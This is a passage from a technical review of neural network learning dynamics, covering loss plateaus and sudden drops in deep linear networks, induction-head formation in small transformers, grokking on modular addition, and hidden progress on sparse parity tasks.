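In the scalar case, learning still accelerates under cross-entropy loss. Suppose the network chooses between two answers, and *ab* is its score in favour of the correct one. The loss is then ln(1 + *e*^(−*ab*)), and *a* grows at the rate *b*/(1 + *e*^(*ab*)), which is still proportional to *b*. If *a* and *b* both start at 0.1, the loss falls faster until it reaches about 31 times its initial rate of decrease, then slows down. In Jermyn's simulations with cross-entropy, a rank-2 target gave two plateaus, and the full-rank case still had none. At rank 10 he had trouble training the network to a perfect solution.

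Adam weakens the scalar argument more. If it moves both components at a constant pace from a start of *a* = *b* = 0.1, the loss falls at a speed of 2*a*(1 − *a*²), which rises about fourfold, compared with 15-fold under gradient flow. Starting at 0.01 instead of 0.1 lengthens the wait before the drop by only about 15%, whereas under gradient flow it doubles the wait.

Adam should therefore shorten plateaus or remove them. Jermyn mostly saw the same behaviour with Adam as before, except that at full rank a plateau came back in every example he tried. He suggested that Adam makes different vectors learn at more similar speeds, so two of them often move toward the same target and one has to change direction later. The vectors' overlap with a target did sometimes rise and then fall, as this explanation predicts. Another commenter cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from single runs.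 Jermyn replied that he had seen more of these reversals with Adam across several random starts, but that he had only tried a few times and had not studied the effect quantitatively. If he is right, this plateau is caused by competition between interchangeable vectors and not by the mechanism in the acceleration argument.

Weight decay had a smaller effect. Lawrence Chan repeated the simulations with ten random starts and found that weight decay prolonged the first exponential phase. At rank 1, a variant of Adam with weight decay seemed only to speed everything up.

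### Deep linear networks

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived the two-number equations before the debate about circuits began, in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*. They studied networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. Stacking such layers adds no expressive power, because the product of several matrices is another matrix. But it changes how the network learns, since the gradient on each layer depends on the other layers.

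They broke the correlation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, called modes, by a singular value decomposition. Each mode has a strength *s*, a direction in the input and a direction in the output. If the weights start out suitably aligned with the modes, each mode learns separately and obeys

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab)$$

where *a* measures how strongly the first layer carries the mode and *b* how strongly the second does. Stronger modes come first, because the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/*s*. Take two modes with strengths 1 and 0.25, and let *ab* start at 0.0001 for both. The strong mode is half-learned at *t* = 4.6 and the weak one at about *t* = 15.6. The loss falls in two steps. The later step removes only a sixteenth as much loss and takes four times as long.

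The alignment is a strong requirement, but it doesn't seem to have to be exact for the results to hold. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network from small random weights on 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features, and the formula approximated its learning curves reasonably well. It did the same for a network with a nonlinear activation function, though they warned that this probably depends on the problem. They did not expect the solutions to stay accurate once a network's activations leave the nearly linear range around zero.

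A mode is a poor model of a circuit such as the induction circuit, because a mode is one direction of a linear map, while an induction circuit looks something up in the text. These networks show that a plateau and a drop can arise without anything we would ordinarily call an algorithm. Such a drop does mark a new product of layers that had to grow together, but whether that product counts as a new circuit depends on how broadly we define "circuit".

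### From one saddle point to the next

After a linear network learns its strongest mode, it has almost no gradient left except on modes that are still close to zero, so it is near another saddle point. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) conjectured that a deep linear network with very small initial weights passes a series of saddle points, and that the rank of its map rises each time. They proved this for the passage between the first two. They also found that wide networks with small initial weights start close to a saddle point and far from any global minimum, while those with large initial weights start close to a global minimum and far from any saddle point.

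*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) shows that a two-layer linear network whose weights start at scale ρ stays near each saddle point for a time proportional to ln(1/ρ), then moves to the next in a time that doesn't depend on ρ. As in the scalar case, a smaller ρ makes the plateaus in the loss longer without changing the width of the drops.

According to *The Implicit Bias of Depth* (2019), two-layer networks need an exponentially small initialization to learn one mode at a time, while deeper networks need only a polynomially small one. The stepwise pattern is therefore more plausible in deep networks at realistic scales than the two-component case suggests.

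Real training also uses random batches, which could in principle push a network off a saddle point early. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, modelled the batch noise as random forces that depend on the weights. They concluded that the noise does not fundamentally change how the network moves between saddle points. Their exact results assume aligned and balanced weights, so these results support using gradient flow mainly where the simple equations already apply.

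Balance is a reasonable assumption for two layers of similar size with small random weights. As Saxe and colleagues point out, *a* and *b* then measure the lengths of two random vectors with many entries, and such lengths are nearly equal. If the start is deliberately unequal, with *a* = 10 and *b* = 0.001, training raises *b* to about 0.1 and changes *a* by less than one part in ten thousand. The loss falls quickly, but nearly all the learning happens in one layer. This helps to explain why *Get rich quick* (2024) found that linear networks learn new internal features rapidly only from balanced starts. The paper also reports that in nonlinear networks, an imbalance that makes the earlier layers learn faster can speed up feature learning, and that it shortened the time to grokking in modular arithmetic.

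### The same pattern in other architectures

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) extended this account to convolutional and attention-based networks. The paper uses "unit" to mean a neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. Any solution that a narrow network settles into also exists in a wider one, for example with the extra units set to zero, and there it is usually a saddle point. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrow one during a plateau, then start using one more unit during the drop in loss.

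The equations show two reasons why units or directions grow one after another. In linear networks, the order depends on the data, because stronger modes grow faster. When Zhang and colleagues made all modes equally strong, only the first plateau remained. In simplified attention layers without the usual normalisation of attention weights, the order depends mainly on the random initial values, because growth resembles *dv*/*dt* = *v*², which turns a small lead into a large one. If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008, the second is still below 0.04 when the first reaches 1. Under exponential growth, the second would have reached 0.8.

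This difference leads to two predictions about size. Adding heads should shorten the plateaus, because the gaps between the best starting values are smaller and the next head follows sooner. Adding neurons to a linear network should make little difference. Simulations confirmed both predictions. Plateaus also shortened as Zhang and colleagues increased the scale of the initial weights, and they generally don't expect this stepwise learning when those weights are large and random.

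The loss can show plateaus and sudden drops even if training does not start near a saddle point. When training began with large weights of low rank plus a small disturbance, the loss of a linear network fell exponentially from the start and only later showed plateaus and sudden drops. This pattern depends on whether the weights begin close to a configuration in which the network acts as if it had too few units for the task, and whether training keeps them close to such configurations as it leaves each saddle point. Networks with the tanh activation function do not meet the second condition. They start out much like linear networks, but nothing then drives their weights toward the next saddle point.

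The analysis of training covers two-layer networks, and parts of it are heuristic. Zhang and colleagues saw similar steps in many of the deeper networks they simulated, but they only conjecture about the mechanism there. If their list of saddle points were complete under reasonable assumptions, any plateau in the loss would indicate that the network was computing something a smaller network could compute. They have found no counterexample, but whether the list is complete remains open.

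## Does the same mathematics hold in a small transformer?

The scalar models assume that the qualities of two components multiply. Checking whether attention heads behave this way requires working out the gradients of an actual attention model. Three recent papers make this manageable by showing that, on simple tasks, a few numbers describe nearly everything a small transformer learns.

### An induction circuit in three numbers

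Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a labelling task. The input lists *N* pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then repeats one of the items. The network has to output that item's label. The pairings are random and change with each example, so memorising them doesn't help, but an induction circuit solves the task.

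They first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no feed-forward layers (the parts of a transformer that process each position separately). In the trained weights, one simple pattern dominated each of the two attention layers and the output layer, and together these patterns formed an induction circuit.

To derive equations, they simplified the network further. Each layer places its output beside its input instead of adding the two, one matrix replaces the separate query and key matrices, and there are no value matrices. With vectors of 32 entries, this model has 28,672 weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that training changes only 19 fixed combinations of them if the weights start at zero, the data have no preferred direction, and every step uses the exact average gradient. In their experiments, three of the 19 grew large:

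- α sets how strongly each label attends, in the first layer, to the item before it.
- β sets how strongly the repeated item attends, in the second layer, to positions where the first layer has written that same item.
- γ sets how strongly the output layer copies what the second layer has found.

They then trained the model with only these three combinations free to change. The loss curve was almost the same, and the circuit formed slightly earlier. So the other 16 are not needed to explain the drop.

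### Following the product term through the plateau

Exact formulas require two more assumptions: all the vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, and the repeated item always comes from the last pair. Let *p* be the share of first-layer attention that the last label gives to its own item. The equations for β and α can then be written as

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} = \gamma\,p\,R, \qquad \frac{d\alpha}{dt} = \beta\,(1-p)\,\gamma\,p\,R, \qquad p = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{e^{\alpha}+2N-2}$$

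*R* collects the remaining factors, which depend on how wrong the prediction still is, and stays close to 1/*N* for most of the plateau. The first equation contains *p*, which grows with α, so better first-layer attention speeds up learning in the second layer. The second equation contains β, so better matching speeds up learning in the first layer. The acceleration argument depends on this mutual reinforcement, which here follows from the gradients of an attention model.

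Solving the equations numerically for *N* = 16 gives the following values. Time is again the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

| Time | γ | β | α | *p* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3% | 0.97 |
| 300 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 4% | 0.97 |
| 500 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 6% | 0.96 |
| 600 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 16% | 0.94 |

At the start, only γ has a gradient. Copying lowers the loss slightly, from 1 to 1 − 1/(2*N*), even while both layers spread their attention evenly. The loss then stays almost flat.

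Once γ is in place, β begins to grow while α is still zero. An evenly spread first layer gives the right item a share of about 1/(2*N*), which is weak but enough for the second layer to use. α can grow only after β has. While *p* is small, the two equations imply that α is about β²/2 and that β then grows at a rate of about *e*^(β²/2)/(2*N*²). Between times 100 and 600, the growth rate of β increases about 8-fold and that of α about 80-fold. Over roughly the next 30 units of time, the loss falls below 0.1.

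Feedback from the first layer makes learning much faster. If α stayed at zero, the same equations would take about 9,000 units to halve the loss, instead of about 630. The second layer can still eventually find the right label while the first layer only averages, because the repeated item comes from the last pair. Only the last label comes after that item, so an averaging first layer can leave a trace of the item only at that label's position. If the item came from an earlier pair, later positions would also contain traces of it, and the right label would be harder to identify from averages.

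This model combines two explanations that can't be distinguished by the shape of a loss curve. The plateau begins with a one-way sequence, in which copying makes matching useful and matching makes the previous-item attention useful. It ends with matching and the previous-item attention reinforcing each other. Copying lowers the loss a little without the other two, whereas in the scalar model no component is useful alone.

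### Two attention parameters near a saddle point

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers to predict the next state of ten-state Markov chains from the sequence so far. In a Markov chain, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. With enough different chains in the training data, a two-layer transformer first learned to predict each state according to how often it had occurred. The loss then stayed flat before dropping abruptly as the network learned which states tended to follow the current one. An induction circuit made these later predictions by averaging over all earlier occurrences of the current state.

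The reduced model has eight independent parameters, plus a set of numbers that let each layer attend more to particular distances in the sequence. Two parameters dominate its learning. δ sets first-layer attention to the previous state and corresponds to α in the labelling task. β sets how strongly the second layer matches the current state against the first layer's output. Separate weights mix the outputs of four routes through the network, such as the first layer alone or the second layer alone.

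This model reproduced the shape of the full transformer's loss curve in five runs from different random starts. In each, the loss plateaued at the value for simple state frequencies, then fell sharply to the value for the induction solution. Most of the other attention parameters stayed at zero. The comparison applies to training on an unlimited supply of chains, and the reduced model learned only from the prediction at the end of each sequence.

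A rough calculation suggests that the plateau lies at a saddle point, because the first term that changes the loss is the product βδ. Gibson and colleagues then found smaller terms that this calculation misses. Near the plateau, where β and δ are close to zero, the loss is approximately

$$L \approx L_0 - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta - k\,\beta\delta$$

*L*₀ is the loss on the plateau, and the letter *k* stands here for the strength of the product term. Gradient flow turns this into

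$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx c_\beta + k\,\delta, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx c_\delta + k\,\beta$$

The terms with *k* represent the mutual reinforcement. The constants *c*_β and *c*_δ give each component a small gradient of its own, so β and δ can each start to grow even if the other has not.

The constant for β comes from the kind of poor substitute that Nanda and Lieberum had proposed. Even when the first layer only averages, the current state is slightly over-represented in that average at positions that hold its usual successors, so matching helps a little. The constant for δ arises because the next state in these chains is slightly more likely than chance to match the state just before the current one. Attending to the previous state therefore helps directly, through a route that the finished circuit doesn't use.

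Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing the second-to-last state of each sequence with a newly drawn one. This removes the direct benefit of previous-state attention but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. If *c*_δ is zero, δ can grow only through β. Since β grows in proportion to time, δ should then grow with the square of time, as it did in the reduced model. In the unaltered task, both β and δ grew in proportion to time.

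The components are coupled, but the coupling isn't what initially moves the network off the plateau in the original task. Once β and δ are large enough, the softmax (which turns matching scores into attention weights) makes the loss very sensitive to further growth, and the network quickly reaches the induction solution. The equations also explain why the network reliably grows both parameters in the positive direction. With a pure product term, making both negative would lower the loss just as much.

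### Context length and burstiness

According to Muşat and colleagues, an induction circuit takes longer to form in longer contexts, and the time grows with the square of the number of pairs, *N*. They proved that γ passes one half first, after a time proportional to *N*. β and then α follow, each after a time proportional to *N*². One factor of *N* comes from the first layer, which gives the right item about 1/(2*N*) of its attention. The other comes from the second layer, which spreads its attention over the context in the same way. Simulations in which only these three parameters could change agreed with the predicted scaling.

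In the proof, the circuit counts as present when all three parameters exceed one half. For *N* = 16, the parameters reach that point at about time 450, when the loss is still 0.965 and the first layer gives the right item only 5% of its attention. The proof therefore concerns a moment on the plateau, well before the drop. But in the same equations, the drop comes near time 2.5*N*² when *N* is large, so it follows the same scaling.

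Gibson and colleagues found a much weaker effect. In their task, formation time grows like *N*/log *N*, where *N* is now the sequence length, or like *N*/(log *N*)² if the network learns from predictions at every position. Doubling the context from 512 to 1,024 would multiply the time by about 1.8 in the first case and 1.6 in the second, whereas doubling the number of pairs in the labelling task would multiply it by 4.

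The likely reason is repetition. In the labelling task, only one pair in the context is relevant, however long the context is. With ten states, the current state appears roughly *N*/10 times, so a longer sequence also contains more evidence.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026), which shares many authors with the labelling study, analyses the effect of repetition. It uses "burstiness" for the tendency of a word or an association to appear several times in one document and not at all in most others. The paper proves that if the relevant pair appears *b* times in a context with many more irrelevant pairs than relevant ones, the average gradient on the induction circuit is *b* times as large. Each copy of the relevant pair contributes equally to the gradient, while the irrelevant pairs contribute no consistent signal.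 Doubling the gradient on every parameter of the circuit roughly halves the number of steps gradient descent needs, so the plateau and the drop each become about half as long.

In language models, longer contexts seem to have the opposite effect, reducing the number of steps before induction heads emerge. Under the rule that Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider fitted, doubling the context length raises the number of training tokens needed by about 30%. But with the same batch size, each step processes twice as many tokens, so the number of steps falls by about a third. Neither derived law predicts this. Language models learn from every position, and ordinary text contains many kinds of repetition, so the labelling task is probably a worse guide here than the fitted rule.

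### Competition from a memorised answer

The 2026 study by Musat and colleagues also shows how a second solution can delay circuit formation. Their theory covers a broad class of tasks that require looking up information in the context. For a two-layer model with one head per layer, it reduces the learned attention and output weights to 28 coordinates. Of the four that mattered in training, three form the induction circuit and the fourth stores fixed associations in the weights, such as "Turing" after "Alan".

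To test whether these four directions were enough, they projected the network back onto them after every training step, which removed anything it had learned in other directions. The circuit and the memorised solution developed much as they did in the unrestricted network. This shows that no other part of the network is needed for the learning they observed. The result doesn't by itself show that the three parts of the circuit accelerate each other, and the paper's theorems concern the gradient on the circuit as a whole.

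The memorised solution developed first, because it needs only one coordinate. Once it answers a question correctly, there is almost no error left on that question to train the circuit. Let *f*ᵣ be the share of questions about rare tokens, which the network can't memorise, and *f*ᵥ the share of the remaining questions where the context contradicts the usual association. A text about the mathematician Alan Baker would be one such case. Musat and colleagues prove that a fully developed memorised solution multiplies the average gradient on the circuit by approximately

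$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v$$

If both shares are 10%, the factor is 0.19, and the circuit takes about five times as long to form under gradient descent. The visible drop also shrinks, since the circuit can correct only the answers that memorisation gets wrong. With Adam, the delay should be shorter.

In the Markov-chain task, such competition can prevent the circuit from forming at all. Gibson and colleagues varied the number of different chains in the training data. With fewer than about 94, the network usually memorised the chains and never formed an induction circuit. They trained 64 networks with 94 chains, and each either formed the circuit fairly early or had not formed it after 50,000 steps.

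To test whether the outcome depends on the relative speed at which the induction and memorising circuits form, the researchers reduced the gradient on previous-state attention without changing what the network computed. This roughly doubled the number of chains needed for an induction circuit to form. Making memorisation easier, by telling the network which chain had produced each sequence, raised the number about tenfold. When an induction circuit did form, the loss dropped sharply. The memorising circuit, which used attention and feed-forward layers in both halves of the network, developed more gradually.

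Circuits can also compete with each other. In a three-layer network with one head per layer, any two of the layers can form an induction circuit. Musat and colleagues varied two of the initial weights and recorded which pair won. A circuit with large initial weights in its own components did not always win. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 (the 1-2 circuit) needed a large initial weight in one of its own components and in a component of the 2-3 circuit. They suggest that strengthening the 2-3 circuit suppresses the 1-3 circuit, which allows the 1-2 circuit to win. They describe the 1-2 and 1-3 circuits as cooperative because both rely on the same attention pattern in layer 1. The 2-3 circuit competes with both.

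### What the equations leave out

These derivations support the acceleration argument with a calculated mechanism instead of an analogy, but only for attention models much simpler than a language model. Both the labelling model and the reduced Markov model lack feed-forward layers and layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors between layers. Musat and colleagues also leave both out of their main analysis, but argue that their results extend to networks that have them. Normalisation could change the growth equations, because the size of a component's output would no longer depend only on its own weights.

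Merging the query and key matrices also removes a product that real heads have. The gradient on the query matrix is proportional to the key matrix, and vice versa, so neither can grow if both start at zero, whereas the merged matrix can. The two studies by Muşat's group also fix or omit the value matrices, so the first-layer head doesn't have to learn to copy. An ordinary head has more factors to learn, and the scalar models suggest that this could lengthen the plateau. Ordinary heads did learn the same structure in the first labelling experiment, but that doesn't show whether they followed the same equations during training.

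Most of the derivations use one head per layer and artificial data. The exact formulas don't cover networks with many interchangeable heads. Previous-token attention is probably more useful on its own in real text, so the terms that don't depend on the other component could matter more there. Gibson and colleagues found that their timing law doesn't capture some effects of more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings.

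Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, kept the artificial data but trained standard transformer designs, which include normalisation and feed-forward layers. Each context is a list of independent random vectors, followed by a final vector that is a noisy, transformed copy of one of them. The network has to predict the vector that came after the original, up to a fixed transformation. It has no associations to memorise and can identify the original only by its correlation with the final vector.

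In a two-layer network of the Llama 3 design, the loss stayed flat, dropped sharply, and flattened again. Scores for previous-token attention and induction attention stayed near chance during the first plateau and rose close to their maximum during the drop. Gonon and colleagues found that the drop and the rise in scores also coincided in other networks that learned the task. These networks used the Llama 3 and GPT-2 designs, with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. Poor choices of architecture or training settings could change when the drop came and how sharp it was, or keep the network from learning at all.

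The joint rise is consistent with the acceleration argument, but also with a one-way sequence in which the second head forms soon after the first. Gonon and colleagues' own theory doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because it describes the end of training in a simplified attention model, where the loss approaches zero while the weights keep growing and attention becomes increasingly concentrated on the matching position.

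## What changes inside a network while its loss is flat?

In most of the networks that researchers have examined closely for changes before a sudden loss drop, parts of the mechanism were measurable well before the drop, sometimes thousands of training steps earlier. In the match-and-copy task of Gonon and colleagues, however, attention scores stayed near chance until the loss dropped, so the circuit seemed to form during the drop itself.

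### Modular addition: the circuit comes first

The best-documented case is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. To produce grokking, Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on only 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each step used the whole training set, so one epoch (a pass through the training data) was one step.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the trained network finds the answer:

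1. The network turns each number *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), a point on a circle. Here *w* is 2π*k*/113, and the whole number *k* is the frequency.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the two points into cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)). Adding 113 to the sum leads back to the same point on the circle, so this step takes care of the remainder.
3. The output layer gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct.

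With a single frequency, the second-highest answer would score 99.8% as high as the correct one. The network therefore adds up the scores from five frequencies, whose peaks coincide only at the correct answer. A sum of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything else from those scores, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise.

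Knowing the finished algorithm, they could look for it in earlier snapshots. They used two progress measures, meaning numbers computed from a network's internals that track how far a mechanism has formed:

- **Restricted loss** keeps only the parts of the output scores that the algorithm uses and deletes the rest. It shows how well the circuit would do alone. Nanda and Lieberum had earlier called it trigonometric loss.
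- **Excluded loss** deletes the five frequencies and keeps the rest. It uses the training examples only. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies and mostly survive the deletion, so a rising excluded loss means that the network relies more on the circuit.

These measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
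| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit thus began to form about 8,000 epochs before the test loss dropped, but neither loss curve showed it during that time.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same order in networks that learned group operations, a generalisation of addition that includes applying one reordering of a list after another. In the run it describes in detail, circuit formation lasted from epoch 2,200 to epoch 87,000, and the test loss dropped only after that.

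### What the drop in grokking measures

In grokking, the test loss drops long after the training loss has fallen. Test loss depends on more than the circuit, because a network that has memorised its training pairs gives more or less arbitrary scores to all other pairs, and these interfere with the circuit's correct scores. The test loss becomes low only once the circuit is strong and the memorised solution has been removed.

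Weight decay removes the memorised solution. Once the circuit handles the training examples, the memorised answers contribute little, but the weights that store them still add to the penalty. With Nanda and colleagues' settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step, so a weight that the gradient no longer maintains halves about every 700 steps. The cleanup phase lasted 4,600 steps. Part of the sudden drop therefore reflects the removal of the memorised solution rather than the formation of the circuit.

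Weight decay probably also drives the formation of the circuit. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout that phase, and the networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Nanda and Lieberum found that a network with a hundredth of the weight decay still grokked but took 60 times as long. The acceleration argument concerns only the gradient of the loss, so the original networks, with their strong weight decay, are not a clean test of it.

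It is also unclear how gradually the circuit grew. Nanda and colleagues describe the growth as the "gradual amplification" of structure in the weights. But in an earlier write-up, from 2022, Nanda and Lieberum reported a phase change in trigonometric loss between about epochs 8,000 and 12,000. The descriptions are compatible if the circuit grew slowly for thousands of epochs and then much faster. Nanda and colleagues also note a bend in the restricted loss where grokking begins.

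### Sparse parities: progress without memorisation

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied a plateau that didn't involve memorisation, because their networks received new examples at every step. Each input is a string of *n* random bits, written as +1 or −1. The label is the product of a fixed set of *k* bits, which the network has to identify. With *n* = 50 and *k* = 3, there are 19,600 possible sets.

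This task is an extreme case of components that are useful only together. Knowing two of the three relevant bits doesn't help predict the label, because the product of those two bits is uncorrelated with it. In nearly all the kinds of network that Barak and colleagues tried, the error stayed flat for a long time and then fell rapidly. The exceptions were wide networks with a polynomial activation function, whose error fell steadily from the start.

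Two findings suggest that the networks don't find the right bits by searching at random. If they did, a few runs should succeed almost at once, but none of the million runs did. The length of the plateau also depended far more on the initial weights than on which examples the network saw. For this task, at least, both findings count against the random-walk explanation that Nanda and Lieberum considered for circuits.

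The gradient in fact favours the right bits from the first step. Take a single neuron that adds up all the bits and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose training rewards outputs that correlate with the label *y*. The average gradient on the weight of bit *i* is then

$$g_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x_i\;\mathbf{1}(x_1 + \dots + x_n \ge 0)\,\big]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the sum of the bits is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If bit *i* is relevant, it cancels out of the label, and *y x*ᵢ is the product of the *k* − 1 other relevant bits. If bit *i* is irrelevant, *y x*ᵢ is a product of *k* + 1 bits. The sign of the sum correlates more strongly with products of fewer bits, so the relevant weights have larger gradients. Barak and colleagues call the difference between the smallest relevant gradient and the largest irrelevant one the Fourier gap, because these correlations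 are the Fourier coefficients of a function of bits.

When two of 101 input bits are relevant, the average gradient is about 0.04 on each relevant weight and 0.0004 on each irrelevant one. A single example contributes −1, 0 or +1, so the noise is larger than the signal at first, and the accumulated signal matches it after about 300 examples. With four relevant bits, the average gradient on the relevant weights is only 0.0004, and matching the noise takes about three million examples. Throughout this period, the relevant weights drift in a consistent direction while the others wander.

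Barak and colleagues saw this drift when they plotted individual weights. The relevant weights grew during the plateau, but the loss did not visibly fall until they were larger than all the others.

### A plateau with exact equations

Barak and colleagues also analysed a simpler network, in which the bits are divided into *k* groups with one relevant bit in each. The network computes a weighted sum for each group and multiplies the sums together. If *v*ᵢ is the weight of the relevant bit in group *i*, gradient flow gives

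$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \prod_{j \neq i} v_j$$

This is the product model from the acceleration argument, without the term that stops the growth once the task is solved. The relevant weights grow exponentially if there are two groups, and faster than exponentially if there are three or more.

With three groups and every weight starting at 1, the relevant weights follow *v* = 1/(1 − *t*) and become infinitely large, with perfect accuracy, at *t* = 1. The irrelevant weights don't change on average, but they add noise to each sum. With 100 bits per group, *v* has to reach about 3.5 before the error falls from 50% to 49%, which takes 71% of the training time. With 10,000 bits per group, it takes 97%. The relevant weights can therefore grow to many times their original size before accuracy reaches 51%.

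Barak and colleagues proved that, with three or more relevant bits, the share of training a network spends above 49% error approaches 100% as the total number of bits grows. The mechanism starts forming at the first step, and its growth accelerates throughout.

### Attention that improves before the loss

More recent evidence comes from transformers whose training loss plateaus. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and write out 16 more. The first output repeats the first input, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17. The attention head should therefore attend to the one or two inputs that the current output depends on, and they measured the share of all attention that went to those positions.

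This share rose from near zero to about 0.8 during training, more gradually than the loss fell. Between steps 50 and 150, the share rose noticeably while the loss barely changed. The model used attention without the softmax, which rules out the softmax as the cause of the plateau. Gopalani and Hu report similar results with ordinary attention, with more layers and heads, and with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam.

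During the plateau, the network soon learned to copy the first number, but its other outputs became repetitive. Within about 50 steps, about 80% of outputs were the same as the next one. The network's internal vectors at different output positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Training produced both effects, since neither was present at initialisation. Both then faded as attention improved, while the loss was still nearly flat.

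Gopalani and Hu found the same repetition and near-parallel vectors early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly released language models. They did not check attention patterns in these models. Their results suggest that language models pass through a similar degenerate state, but are not evidence that circuits in those models form before a drop.

### Intermediate results that do not yet lower the loss

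Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks and looked inside them for the intermediate results of standard algorithms, such as the carry bit in addition. They did 18,544 training runs, and no network saw an example twice. On six of the tasks, the loss of the best model at each amount of computation stayed flat or fell slowly as computation increased, then dropped. Those curves compare separately trained models, but the loss also dropped abruptly within individual runs.

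Naidu and colleagues used linear probes to find out what a network had computed. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one quantity from the network's internal vectors. They trained a probe for each layer and position, and compared the results with those from probes on networks with random weights. The probes could detect several intermediate results before the loss dropped, which they call quiet features. These include the carry bit in addition and multiplication, and the list of points still to visit in breadth-first search, a method for exploring a set of connected points.

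Other intermediate results became readable only during or after the drop. One of the tasks is to find the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. Before the drop, a probe could detect whether the previous number was negative. The largest sum of any stretch ending at the current position, the main quantity in the standard algorithm, became readable only later.

Naidu and colleagues then tested whether the networks use the quiet features. They edited the internal vectors to remove the direction that a probe had found, and compared the damage with the damage from removing a random direction.

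| Task | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Next bit of the first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Next bit of the first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
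| Multiplication, 16 bits | Next bit of the first number | −0.05 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Places still to visit | −43.6 |

The carry bit clearly matters. The results for the next bit of the first number are hard to interpret, because addition requires that bit. The network may hold copies of it in other directions or layers, in which case removing one direction would have no effect.

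The removals show that the networks need this information to do the task, but not that the probes had detected an early version of the same component on the plateau. For many quiet features, the probes did worse again in models trained with more computation, after the drop in loss. Naidu and colleagues suggest that those models may have switched to representing the same quantity differently.

A network can learn a quiet feature by gradient descent if the feature lowers the loss by too little to see on a plot. The acceleration argument relies on the assumption that components have this small effect at the start.

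### Language models and the problem of hindsight

According to Barez and colleagues, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that circuits which use attention to recall facts formed during a plateau, and that performance then improved rapidly. They also cite a study of syntax in which attention patterns formed before a grammatical ability, but during a drop in the loss rather than on a plateau before it.

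Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually work out the finished mechanism, derive a measure from it, and apply the measure to earlier snapshots. A measure chosen this way is bound to be high at the end of training, so the only real finding is when it starts to rise. Researchers also cannot use it to predict a drop in a new training run, because details such as the five frequencies differ from run to run. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when a phase change will happen, even with their measures. Gopalani and Hu's attention measure is a partial exception, since they could have defined it before training.

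### Does gradual growth refute the acceleration argument?

A mechanism that grows gradually while the loss is flat can still accelerate, so the later drop need not be only an effect of how the loss responds to a nearly complete mechanism. In the two-component model, components that both start at 0.01 grow exponentially and reach about 0.20 by time 3, when the loss has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.46. Measurements of the components would show steady progress over this period, while the loss curve would look like a plateau that is just about to end. The loss falls fastest well after time 3.

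So the acceleration argument predicts hidden progress. If the components did not change at all until the drop, that would be stronger evidence against the argument, because nothing could have been building up.

The evidence shows that a mechanism can begin to form well before the loss drops. In modular addition, the gap was about 8,000 epochs. In the parity network with exact equations, formation begins at the first step, however late the drop comes. Comparing snapshots from just before and just after a drop to find its cause may therefore miss components that were already in place.

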